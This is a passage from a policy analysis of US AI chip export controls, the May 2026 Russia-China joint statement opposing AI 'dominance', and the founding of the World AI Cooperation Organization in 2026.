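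The European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan introduced their own restrictions. A separate foreign direct product rule covers Russia, where Nvidia stopped all sales in March 2022. Russian buyers have since relied on intermediaries such as the Indian company that sold them servers with H100s.

Russia and China have different grievances. The United States restricted chip exports to China because of what China might do with AI, but it cut off Russia's supply of chips, aircraft parts and oil-refining equipment because of the war in Ukraine. The charge that Washington uses AI as a geopolitical tool fits China's case much better than Russia's.

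### The changes of 2024 to 2026

In its last months the Biden administration issued four more updates, which Allen and Goldston (2025) call far-reaching in *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export*. On 2 December 2024 the bureau added 140 companies to the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. It also controlled high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and "dramatically" widened the foreign direct product rule, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) reports that the new restrictions also covered 24 types of manufacturing equipment and three software tools.

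In January 2025, the diffusion rule extended chip controls to the whole world and divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies, including Japan and the Netherlands, could buy freely. Most other countries, among them India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland, could import only a limited amount of computing power. China, Russia and other embargoed states remained barred from buying. The rule also introduced the first controls on the trained parameters of the most advanced closed models.

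This rule came closest of all the American measures to the conduct that Russia and China describe, because it would have let Washington decide how much AI compute most of the world could have. But on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. The department argued that the rule would stifle American innovation and damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. On the same day, it warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could violate American export controls.

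In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, and Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and commitments. In July the administration promised to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from such sales to China. According to the Institute for Progress, Chinese regulators then banned H20 imports, ostensibly to promote domestic chips.

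**The H200** is a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and that AMD could sell its MI325X there, in exchange for 25% of the proceeds, JD Supra reports. A few weeks earlier, he had refused to allow sales of a chip from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Two existing chips could meet these limits, whereas in 2023 Nvidia had designed a chip to fit the government's limits at the time.

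An applicant must certify that several conditions are met. The sale must not cause delays for American customers, and production for China must not take factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users. Total shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to American customers. The buyer must screen remote users of the chips, and the seller must disclose any in Russia, Iran and several other countries. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment. The bureau expected about 100 more applications a year.

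The administration collects its 25% as an import tariff on chips that enter the United States before going on to China. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the tariff uses the same chip performance thresholds as the licensing rule.

When Putin and Xi met in May 2026, the main rules were as follows.

| Buyer and chip | American licensing policy |
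|---|---|
| Buyer in China, H200 or weaker controlled chip shipped from the United States | Case by case, with conditions |
| Buyer in China, Blackwell chip | Presumption of denial |
| Chinese-owned company outside China, any controlled AI chip | Presumption of denial |
| Buyer in Russia, almost any chip | Refusal, with few exceptions |

Russia and China signed the statement when the United States was more willing to sell chips to China than at any point since 2023.

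### "Dominance" as declared policy

American officials have stated their government's aims publicly. In September 2022, three weeks before the first chip rule, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States could no longer be content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies such as advanced chips, and had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Republicans in Congress agreed. In a January 2024 report, the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) argued that simply innovating faster than China would fail, and recommended "denying and delaying China's access to critical technologies". The committee also named semiconductors as one of the chokepoints where China depends on other countries.

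Under Trump, the stated American aim changed from a "lead" in AI to "dominance". The White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which he signed three days after taking office, makes it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The order does not define dominance, but it lists the purposes as human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security.

It did call for an action plan, which the White House published on 23 July 2025. Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) counts over 90 federal actions under three headings: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The plan's introduction describes the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" and predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits.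 Its recommendations include closing gaps in the chip controls, persuading allies to adopt matching ones, and countering Chinese influence in the international bodies that govern AI.

On the same day, Trump signed an order to promote exports of what it calls the American AI technology stack. It directs the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to offer foreign customers complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications for uses such as health care or farming. Selected groups can receive federal loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. The order's stated aims are closer ties with allies, less dependence on adversaries' AI and "continued technological dominance".

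The joint statement opposes the use of AI "to maintain a dominant position", and the American order of January 2025 sets the goal of sustaining dominance. The wording is so close that the reference to the United States would be clear without naming it. Still, the American term is looser than it sounds in translation. Trump also speaks of "energy dominance", meaning the production and export of a lot of oil and gas, and a country that offers to sell its AI to everyone is using a different kind of power from one that withholds it. A government that dislikes the terms of an American package can decline it or buy a Chinese one. This defence of American policy is weaker where the order aims to have other countries adopt American standards and governance models, because that is influence over how those countries are run.

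Pax Silica, a group the State Department launched in Washington on 12 December 2025, brings allied suppliers into the same policy. Its name combines the Latin for peace, as in "Pax Romana", with the mineral from which silicon comes. Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States signed the founding declaration. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026 and India in February.

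The members intend to cooperate across the whole supply chain, from minerals and energy to chip factories, data centres and models. They want to coordinate investment, protect sensitive technology and reduce their dependence on suppliers that could use it to coerce them. Like a Russian-Chinese joint statement, the declaration creates no legal duties and does not name the country it is mainly about, in this case China.

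Pax Silica lets the United States organise the leverage it shares with allies, but its membership has gaps. The Netherlands, home of ASML, took part in the launch without signing, and Taiwan attended only as a guest. China can reasonably see the group as one of the "small circles" its diplomats condemn. The members can answer that China's control of rare earths gave them good reason to look for other suppliers.

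### Security or containment

The bureau argues in the 2023 rule that AI models trained on advanced chips can help to design nuclear, chemical, biological and conventional weapons. It says they can also speed up military decisions, recognise targets, guide hypersonic missiles and assist cyberattacks. It cites a February 2023 assessment by American intelligence agencies that China aims to surpass the military capability of the United States and its allies. The controls also have a human rights purpose. The 2022 rule was meant to slow Chinese surveillance, and The Asia Group reports that the December 2024 controls targeted technologies that enable human rights abuses. The background is Xinjiang, where the Chinese authorities have used facial recognition and predictive policing against the Uyghur minority.

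The day after the first rule, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning accused the United States of abusing export controls to preserve its "sci-tech hegemony". In December 2022 China filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization, and the United States responded that national security was not a matter for trade judges. Chinese ministries have since argued that Washington stretches the concept of national security to cover ordinary commerce in order to contain a competitor.

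The military concern is real. The same H100 can train a chatbot or a targeting system, a seller cannot tell which one a buyer will train, and public tenders show that Chinese military institutes have bought restricted Nvidia chips. But the institutes bought them in small batches, and a country-wide ban is a poor way to stop sales of a few dozen chips at a time. Such a ban can limit sales of hundreds of thousands of chips, and most customers on that scale are commercial companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance.

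Security and primacy are also hard to separate in the American texts. In the 2023 rule, the bureau cites the law behind the controls, under which national security requires the United States to keep its leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing. McGuire, who worked on technology at the National Security Council under Biden and supports the controls, writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that their goal is to "maximize the United States' AI advantage over China". CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* concludes that the restrictions of 2022 to 2024 aimed to trap China in a "technological cul-de-sac" and sustain American dominance.

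The sale of the H200 further weakened the security case for the controls. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said that controls should change with technology and that sales under controlled conditions would strengthen American industry. The position is coherent, since the H200 was no longer Nvidia's best chip, but it makes the danger depend on how far behind China is, and hardly at all on what a Chinese buyer could do with the chip. In the rule, the bureau says the conditions are meant to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States.

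So China is right that the controls serve to preserve a lead, but that does not mean security is a pretext. American officials believe their country's security depends on a lead in AI, and China's 2017 plan suggests that its leaders consider such a lead similarly important.

### Whether the controls have preserved the lead

The evidence is strongest for hardware. In December 2025, McGuire compared Nvidia's and Huawei's published product plans. Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's, and he expected the ratio to reach seventeen by late 2027. Huawei's planned 2026 chips had a lower total processing performance (TPP) than the Ascend 910C, which it was already selling. McGuire generously assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest reported target. Even so, Huawei's output came to about 5% of Nvidia's computing power in 2025, 4% in 2026 and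 2% in 2027.

These projections come from a supporter of the controls and leave out smaller Chinese firms such as Cambricon. But their assumptions favour Huawei, and Epoch AI takes a similar view of Huawei's prospects. Huawei can only use manufacturing processes of the 5 to 7 nanometre class, and a design that stacks circuits to make up for this will not reach its AI chips until 2030.

American companies led in AI chips long before 2022, so the gap does not prove that the controls held China back. The clearest sign of an effect is in memory chips. SemiAnalysis, a research firm cited by McGuire, estimated that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million processor dies (the pieces of silicon at the heart of a chip) in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 AI chips, because it lacked the high-bandwidth memory that the United States had restricted in December 2024. The restrictions on chipmaking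 machines, which keep the most advanced Dutch equipment out of China, have probably done more to limit Chinese production than the ban on finished chips.

The controls have also been evaded on a large scale. TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, so some of the chips sold as Chinese in 2025 were probably made in Taiwan. Many American chips have also been smuggled into China. American prosecutors have brought cases over attempts to ship H100s and H200s there, but these involve far fewer chips than Epoch AI's estimate of the total smuggled. Chinese companies could also legally rent American chips in foreign data centres, which the United States did not move to restrict until late 2026.

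Khan, Burga and colleagues (2025), in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?*, estimated how much of the lead depended on the ban. Without American sales or smuggling, the United States would acquire 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China. If Nvidia could sell the H200 without limits, the ratio would fall to between 1.2 and 6.7. The range is wide because nobody knew how much Chinese companies would buy, or how much American developers would use the newer chips' support for four-bit calculations. Even by the cautious estimate, the ban would account for more than two-thirds of the projected advantage. The actual rule caps sales to China at half of American sales, so it should reduce the lead by less than unlimited sales would.

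The gap between the best Chinese and American models is much narrower than the gap in chips. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to the best American systems with its R1 model. It had trained R1's base model on 2,048 H800s, chips that the 2022 rule had allowed and the 2023 rule banned. According to a January 2026 comparison by Epoch AI, the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023. In December 2026 they were still some months behind.

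By a rough calculation, a seven-month lag is small relative to the American lead in compute. McGuire estimates that the compute used to train a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, grows by a factor of 4.2 a year. At that rate, it grows by a factor of about 2.3 in seven months, whereas the United States has acquired about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022. Chinese developers have kept closer than their chips would suggest by economising on compute, learning from published research and training on the output of American models.

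Critics of the controls take this as proof that they have failed, but DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to compute its biggest constraint, most recently, according to McGuire, in a technical paper of December 2025. No one can observe how good Chinese models would be if their makers had been free to buy chips since 2022. A shortage of chips also limits how many experiments a company can run and how many customers it can serve. A ranking of the best models does not measure these limits, which may be one reason why China's AI firms earn so much less.

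The most serious objection to the controls is that, in the longer term, they encourage China to develop its own technology. Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* records this argument, along with the reply that Chinese policy already sought self-reliance. Both are true, but the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. The low performance limits of 2023 made those customers easier to win. According to *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell*, Huawei's older 910B has a TPP of 5,120 and Cambricon's best chip 4,493, roughly twice that of the H20. Even Huawei's 910C, at 12,032, falls short of the H200's 15,840.

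In December 2025, days after Trump announced sales of the H200, his AI adviser David Sacks said that China was rejecting the chip, as Roy (2026) noted in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*. Khan and colleagues had expected Chinese companies to want the H200 in large numbers, and McGuire had argued that China refused the H20 as a bargaining tactic to obtain something better. The rejection of the H200 suggests that a lack of chips was not Beijing's main grievance, although an American official is not the best witness to Chinese intentions, and the refusal may have been another bargaining position. It fits a government that worries more about depending on American chips in the next crisis than about being denied them this year.

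## May 2026: the Beijing summit and the wording of the statement

Putin and Xi had already made almost the same accusation about AI in Moscow in May 2025, so the changes they made in the 2026 statement, and its timing, are more informative than the accusation itself. Trump had left Beijing five days before they signed it, after agreeing with Xi that the US and Chinese governments would hold talks on AI.

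### Trump's visit and Putin's visit

Trump was in Beijing from 13 to 15 May. He and Xi agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, by CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They issued no joint communiqué. The Moscow Times' *Putin and Xi Sign ‘Multipolar World’ Declaration in Beijing* (2026) reports that Trump had promised sweeping trade deals but left without announcing anything substantive alongside Xi.

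Digital Watch's *Russia–China Summit signals deepening cooperation across AI, industry, and digital economy* (2026) quotes the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying during the visit that the United States and China could discuss AI "because we are in the lead". Around the same time, Trump postponed signing an order on AI and cybersecurity, saying he did not want new rules to slow American leadership or weaken the country's edge over China.

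Putin arrived on 19 May for his 25th visit to China. He brought five deputy prime ministers, the governor of the central bank and the heads of the energy companies Gazprom, Rosneft and Rosatom. He did not get the contract he most wanted, which was for Power of Siberia 2, a pipeline that would carry 50 billion cubic metres of Russian gas to China each year.

The two sides concluded about 40 agreements. Bogusz and Rodkiewicz counted 42 and found only one concrete economic deal among them, for a second railway line across the border at Zabaikalsk. Nine of the others were between educational institutions, seven were between media organisations, and the rest were memoranda or protocols of intent. Tracking People's Daily's *Xi & Putin Outline Shared Vision for Multipolarity* reproduces a Russian list of the main documents, ranging from film production to nuclear research, none of them specifically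 on AI. What the two governments agreed about AI is in the political texts.

### The long statement and the short declaration

Putin and Xi issued two political texts on 20 May, and some news reports confuse them. The longer one, a joint statement on strengthening the partnership and friendly relations between the two countries, contains the AI paragraph. The shorter one, a joint declaration on a multipolar world, sets out four general principles and does not mention AI.

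Much of the confusion is over which document is 47 pages long. Yeni Şafak's *Russia, China sign declaration on multipolar world order* (2026), a report from the Turkish agency Anadolu, says Putin's aide Yury Ushakov told journalists before the visit that the declaration was 47 pages long and set out the main directions of bilateral relations. Euromaidan Press' *Putin and Xi signed “multipolar world” declaration* gives that length for the joint statement instead.

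The texts show that Euromaidan Press is right that the 47-page document is the joint statement rather than the declaration. The declaration has only about 1,000 words in English, which would be about twenty a page. The joint statement has 9,935 words by RBC-Ukraine's count, or about 210 a page, which is plausible for a ceremonial document in large type. Ushakov's description also fits the statement, which covers railways, poultry exports, film festivals and the protection of tigers. The declaration contains no bilateral projects. Ushakov called it "conceptual and programmatic", according to Euromaidan Press' *Beijing endorses Moscow’s ‘root causes’ framing on Ukraine in Putin-Xi joint statement*.

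Under the declaration's third principle, no country or group of countries may "monopolize development advantages", and major powers should restrain themselves and not abuse their strength. The AI sentence applies the same idea to one technology, but it is aimed at other countries, while the declaration addresses all major powers, including Russia and China. Critics noted that the general principles were awkward for Russia, since the declaration also calls for respect for every country's sovereignty and territorial integrity. The headline in Euromaidan Press describes it as a repudiation of what Russia is doing in Ukraine.

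### The AI paragraph, clause by clause

Friends of Socialist China's *China and Russia agree joint statement on Further Strengthening Comprehensive Strategic Cooperation* contains the full statement in English, machine-translated from the Chinese foreign ministry's version. The AI paragraph takes up about 140 of the 11,700 words. It is in the fourth of five parts, among passages on hegemony, sanctions, nuclear weapons and outer space, and directly follows a paragraph on information security.

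The two governments begin by calling AI one of the main factors affecting the speed and quality of economic and social change. In the English version from TASS, which comes from the Russian text, AI technologies are only "becoming one of the significant factors". Neither version presents AI here as a weapon or a danger. This opening supports the complaint that follows, because if AI affects how fast a country develops, a state that restricts access to it is holding back other countries' growth.

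Next, Russia and China promise to promote AI "for good and for all", as translated from the Chinese text, or "in the interests of universal development", as translated from the Russian. This wording is aimed at developing countries, to which China had been presenting AI as a matter of development since 2023.

In the same sentence, the two governments then oppose "individual states" that use AI as a geopolitical tool to maintain their position. The verb "maintain" limits the accusation to a state that already dominates. It would not cover a country that used AI to gain such a position, and China aims to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Read literally, the sentence does not cover alliances either. In their paragraph against sanctions, they condemn measures by "any State, group and alliance of States". They did not use that wording for AI, although Pax Silica, the American-led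 supply chain group, would have been an obvious target.

They then support more international cooperation on AI, both to spread its "dividends" and to address potential risks and challenges, but they do not name any of the risks. The closest they come is an earlier passage on terrorists who use emerging technologies, which does not mention AI.

Russia also welcomes China's initiative to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), but this wording does not oblige Russia to join. China had proposed the organization in July 2025, and it came into being two months after the summit.

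The two sides end the paragraph by reaffirming "further cooperation on the military application" of AI, both bilaterally and in multilateral talks. The Chinese text names one forum, the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons, where states discuss weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. The passage TASS quotes mentions only "relevant multilateral forums".

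Cooperation of this kind could mean building systems together or only discussing them. Zhou reports in *Russia and China compare notes on ‘military use of artificial intelligence’* that Moscow described an earlier meeting in Beijing as "a detailed exchange of assessments", which is closer to discussion.

### "Dominant" and "hegemonic"

The Russian and Chinese versions differ most visibly in the adjective describing the position, which is "dominant" in the Russian and "hegemonic" in the Chinese. "Dominant position" is also a term in competition law, where holding one is generally legal but abusing it is not. The word "hegemony" is itself a criticism, and Chinese officials have used their word for it, *baquan*, that way for decades, not only against the United States. In 1978 China secured a clause against hegemony in its friendship treaty with Japan, and the Soviet Union took the clause as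 directed against it.

A machine translation is weak evidence for any single word in the original. This one turns AUKUS, the defence pact between Australia, Britain and the United States, into the "Okus Alliance". But *baquan* has a standard English equivalent, so the translation is probably reliable here.

The declaration shows the same difference in tone. Reuters' *Russia, China in warning over return to ‘law of the jungle’* (2026) quotes the Russian text, in which some states have tried to "unilaterally manage global affairs". In Tracking People’s Daily's translation of the Chinese text, they have been "wantonly manipulating" those affairs. The Chinese version is sharper in both documents, but both governments object to the same conduct, and neither text gives the other side a loophole.

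The English versions also use different words for the accused countries. TASS has "individual states", the machine translation has "some countries", and *Putin and Xi Plan for Co(de)dependence*, a From Cyberia newsletter post translated from Russian, has "certain states". The post's author has no doubt that the phrase means the United States.

### Other passages on AI, software and export controls

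AI appears in several other places in the statement, mostly in practical contexts:

- The two countries want to expand cooperation in AI, the digital economy and cross-border e-commerce, taking into account each side's laws and development priorities.
- They will explore a mechanism for cooperation on software, with the aim of building digital infrastructure together and bringing open-source software into key industries.
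- They will exchange experience in protecting intellectual property as AI develops.
- They plan to learn from each other's use of AI in construction, alongside joint research on good houses for cold regions.
- Within Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum that China chaired in 2026, they support practical cooperation on information technology, including AI.
- They are willing to coordinate their positions in international organisations on questions of "artificial intelligence science".

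The last item directly follows the main AI paragraph. The two governments give no example, but such coordination might matter in the UN's new scientific panel on AI, for instance. Digital Watch describes the commitment more broadly, as coordination on scientific and policy questions, and sees an attempt to align more systematically in the forums that set standards and norms.

The software mechanism is the most concrete of these proposals and, according to From Cyberia, a new subject for the two countries. It suits Russia's effort to replace Western software, but the newsletter says it will probably achieve little, partly because Russian security officials worry about Chinese espionage.

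The complaint about chips is in a passage where the two governments reaffirm their own duty to control exports under the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. They also oppose "individual countries" that use such mechanisms for the "technical and economic containment" of others.

Russia and China accept export controls that prevent the spread of weapons of mass destruction and reject those that hold back a competitor. But the United States justifies its chip rules partly as controls of the first kind. When the Commerce Department revised the rules in 2023, it argued that models trained on advanced chips could help design such weapons. Both sides could therefore accept the distinction and still disagree about whether to restrict the H100 chip.

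### What the two governments left out

Russia and China did not name the United States in the AI paragraph, although elsewhere in the statement they criticised its planned Golden Dome missile defence system, called its attitude to the expired New START nuclear treaty irresponsible and condemned its strikes on Iran. The simpler explanation is that officials may have reused the 2025 wording, which also left the country unnamed. Xi may also have wanted to protect the AI talks he had just agreed to hold with Trump, but this seems less likely because he signed the passage on Golden Dome.

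They also did not define a "geopolitical tool", and the term could cover at least three kinds of conduct. A state might withhold the chips that others need to develop AI, supply AI so that other countries come to depend on it, or use AI itself to gain a military or propaganda advantage. The earlier statements suggest that the first is the main target, but the first also fits the wording least well, because a government that restricts chip exports is using its control of hardware, not AI. The second would cover the American programme to export complete AI packages, but it could also cover Chinese models and training programmes if they made poorer countries dependent on China.

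In the AI paragraph, the two governments also make no commitment about their own conduct. They only note, support, welcome, oppose and reaffirm. They are more definite elsewhere in the statement. They declare that neither country imposes or supports sanctions that lack the Security Council's approval and conflict with international law. On outer space, they call for talks on a binding treaty and promote a pledge not to be the first to place weapons there. They could have made a similar promise about AI, for example not to cut off other countries' access to their models or to the materials that chipmakers need.

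The AI paragraph also provides for no new joint body, timetable or schedule of meetings. In 2024, Russia and China had agreed to hold regular consultations on AI. Trump and Xi published no joint text, but they had agreed to start a dialogue between governments.

Digital Watch finds the lack of a communiqué after Trump's visit "quite telling" and concludes that China is more comfortable discussing sensitive subjects, such as the military use of AI, with Russia than with the United States. That is a fair account of the tone, but the length of a communiqué is a poor measure of results. Trump's visit was less friendly, yet it produced a more definite plan on AI than the Russian-Chinese summit did, although in May the US-Chinese dialogue was still only a promise.

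### Changes since May 2025

The accusation itself changed little, and most of what stood around it in 2025 disappeared.

| | AI paragraph, May 2025 | AI paragraph, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use as a geopolitical tool | Opposed, with reference to "machine learning" | Opposed, with reference to AI |
| UN role in AI governance | Central | Absent |
| National sovereignty and laws | To be respected | Absent |
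| AI supply chain | Opposes disrupting its stability | Absent |
| Military use of AI | Absent | Cooperation reaffirmed |
| Chinese projects with Russian support | UN resolution, training plan, China-BRICS centre | WAICO |

The change from "machine learning" to "artificial intelligence" makes the sentence slightly broader and matches the rest of the paragraph. The new sentence is also more direct. In the 2025 wording, the technology "should not become" a tool for certain countries, whereas in the 2026 wording Russia and China oppose the countries that use it this way.

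The omission of the UN is more surprising, because support for its central role had been the main positive proposal in 2025. Xinhua put that role in the headline of its report on AI in the 2025 statement. The only new institution in the 2026 paragraph is WAICO, a Chinese project. This could mean that Beijing had begun putting more effort into its own organisation, but it could also result from cutting a long paragraph to a short one. Elsewhere in the 2026 statement, the two governments still uphold the UN's central role in international affairs and its key role in information security.

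The paragraph also moved. In 2025 it was in the part on the international order, with the UN and global governance. In 2026 those subjects have their own part, and the AI paragraph is grouped with arms control and security. The sentence on military AI fits there, but the welcome for WAICO would have fitted better in the next part.

Some points that seem to be missing from the 2026 statement appear elsewhere in it. From Cyberia notes that in 2025 the two governments rejected the use of low-orbit satellite internet to interfere in other countries, a veiled reference to the American company SpaceX. In the 2026 statement it finds no such criticism, only plans to cooperate on satellite internet, which Russia needs more urgently now that its army has lost access to SpaceX's Starlink network. But in the passage on outer space, the two governments still oppose the use of commercial spacecraft to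 interfere in other countries' affairs or intervene illegally in armed conflicts. Similarly, the AI paragraph doesn't mention the AI supply chain, but the passages on trade and information security call for stable supply chains.

### Official reactions

TASS published a separate report on the AI paragraph on the day of the signing, with the opposition to dominance in the headline. Neither president mentions AI by name in the speeches and official summaries that Tracking People's Daily reproduces. Putin talked about trade of nearly $240 billion in 2025, payments in roubles and yuan, and energy supplies. Xi came closest to the subject when he called for cooperation in "frontier fields".

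Putin said only that the statement outlined the priority areas of the relationship. His spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, mainly had to respond to comparisons between the two visits. According to The Moscow Times, he said it made more sense to compare their substance than their "ceremonial trappings". Russia had many documents to show from its visit, but no pipeline deal.

American officials do not appear to have replied publicly to the AI sentence, but Bessent had expressed a very different view the previous week. He presented the American lead as the reason China was willing to talk, whereas Russia and China described one state's use of AI to stay ahead as the opposite of cooperation.

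Readers emphasised different parts of the text. Friends of Socialist China, which describes China and Russia as "the world's two main anti-hegemonic powers", included most of the AI paragraph in its summary but left out the sentence on military use. Lozinskaya (2026), writing for the Asia Society, an American institution, singled out that sentence as alarming and linked it to the automation of warfare and the lack of proper safeguards for AI. She also reported that after the summit Moscow hoped to run its flagship AI model on Chinese chips, which could make Russia dependent on China for a technology whose leader, Putin once said, would rule the world.

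### A routine text or a real alignment

Bogusz and Rodkiewicz, of the Centre for Eastern Studies in Warsaw, call the visit "largely routine" and see no significant change in relations between the two countries. In their view, Russia and China have for years had a de facto alliance that aims to replace the existing order with one centred on China and gives Russia a supporting role. But they say that in the statement China for the first time publicly endorsed the key elements of Russia's hostile policy towards Europe.

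Others gave more weight to the signs of closeness. Aris (2026), in *Russia and China deepen strategic alignment*, described an expansive vision for the partnership. MLex's *China, Russia pledge closer AI, cybersecurity ties during Putin Visit* (2026) led with promises of cooperation on AI and cybercrime. Digital Watch found it normal for the two countries to take similar positions on digital matters, but called this statement "a quite explicit geopolitical signal".

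The accusation is better read as routine, since it had been just as explicit in 2025. Analysts who read the 2026 sentence as a new challenge to Washington missed the earlier version or gave it too little weight. The case for closer alignment has to rest on the additions: the military sentence, the welcome for WAICO and the possible software mechanism. The military sentence restores a subject that was already in the 2024 statement, and the other two additions had no practical results by the time of the summit.

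Chatham House's *China and Russia's strategic duo endures* (2026) describes the relationship as "pragmatic alignment rather than full alliance", which fits the AI paragraph well. Both countries want a world with less American power, but for different reasons. Russia sees it as a way out of isolation, while China wants more room for its own growing influence. China also trades far more with the rest of the world and tries to gain influence by managing that interdependence, whereas Russia often gains leverage from disruption. A general sentence against dominance serves both countries' purposes. Agreeing on a response to chip controls would have been harder, because China still has Western markets and suppliers to protect.

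The alignment is also unequal. From Cyberia points out that Russia welcomes a Chinese organisation without getting Chinese support for any comparable Russian project, and concludes that Russia formally accepts China's leadership in AI. "Formally" is too strong for one sentence of welcome, but Russia is clearly moving towards accepting that leadership. In 2024 each side praised the other's work on AI governance, but in 2025 and 2026 nearly all the praise went to China. Patricia Kim of the Brookings Institution, quoted by Reuters, likewise judged that Xi held a stronger position than either Putin or Trump.

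Alignment is better judged by whether either country accepted a sacrifice or a risk for the other's sake. Opposing American dominance in AI required no sacrifice from either, and welcoming WAICO required little of Russia. Cooperation on energy and software would have required more trust. China has avoided becoming dependent on Russian gas, according to Chatham House, and it let Putin leave without a pipeline contract. On software, where each government would have to trust the other's code, they agreed only to explore the possibility of a mechanism.

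## June to September 2026: the World AI Cooperation Organization and other international bodies

On 16 July 2026, eight weeks after the Beijing summit, Russia signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) with China and 27 other countries. WAICO is the only institution named in the statement's paragraph on AI, so it gives some indication of what the two governments want in place of American leadership. Chinese officials, however, mostly present it as a way to help poorer countries.

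### From proposal to treaty

The Chinese government proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025, three days after the White House published its AI action plan. CGTN (2026), the international channel of Chinese state television, says Beijing did so to practise multilateralism and to respond to developing countries' wish to close the digital divide. Xi promoted the idea at the leaders' meeting of the Asia-Pacific forum APEC in South Korea on 1 November 2025. By 17 June 2026 the government was stepping up preparations and inviting all countries to take part, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

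Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July. Xi announced the creation of WAICO the next day, when he opened the World AI Conference there. Neither event put the organisation into operation. 新华社's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), a Chinese-language Xinhua report, describes the agreement as the legal foundation for formally establishing the organisation later.

A state that signs a treaty of this kind is usually not bound by it until it ratifies or accepts it. China was the first country to ratify the agreement. Its legislature did so on 6 November, in a one-sentence decision that 北京日报's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026) reproduces. The Russian government published its acceptance on 18 November. Казаков (2026) reports in *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* that the Russian foreign ministry is to notify the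 Chinese government, which suggests that China keeps the treaty's records and counts the ratifications.

More countries signed after the ceremony, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said on 9 November that there were 38 founding members, according to *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026).

| Date of signature in 2026 | Countries |
|---|---|
| 16 July | China, Russia, Belarus, Brazil, Cuba, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Serbia, Venezuela and 18 others |
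| 30 July | Dominica |
| 31 July | Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo, Vietnam |
| By 9 November | One more country |

The names of the countries in the 16 July group come from the Chinese foreign ministry and Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026). MITSMR Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* counts 12 Asian and 10 African countries in that first group, which leaves seven for Europe and Latin America. The later names come from Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

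Accounts differ on which senior Russian official signed the agreement. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, names Maxim Oreshkin, deputy head of Putin's administration. *Более 25 стран договорились о создании организации по сотрудничеству в сфере ИИ* (2026), from the Russian government newspaper Российская газета, names the digital minister, Maksut Shadaev.

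### Aims, powers and relation to the UN

The Chinese foreign ministry's summary of the agreement describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. It is to promote international cooperation on AI and its global governance, and to keep the technology developing in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026), from the Russian state agency 俄罗斯卫星通讯社, puts more weight on wider access to AI technology and services and on safe, ethical and trustworthy solutions. Neither summary mentions dominance, hegemony or export controls.

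Xinhua calls WAICO the world's first intergovernmental organisation for AI. Governments had worked together on AI before, for example in the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, launched in 2020, but it was voluntary and had no founding treaty.

The agreement covers WAICO's functions, structure, decision-making and membership, but the official summaries do not give the voting rule, the members' financial contributions or the number of ratifications needed for the treaty to take effect. In August WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), a report by SESEC, a European standardisation office in China.

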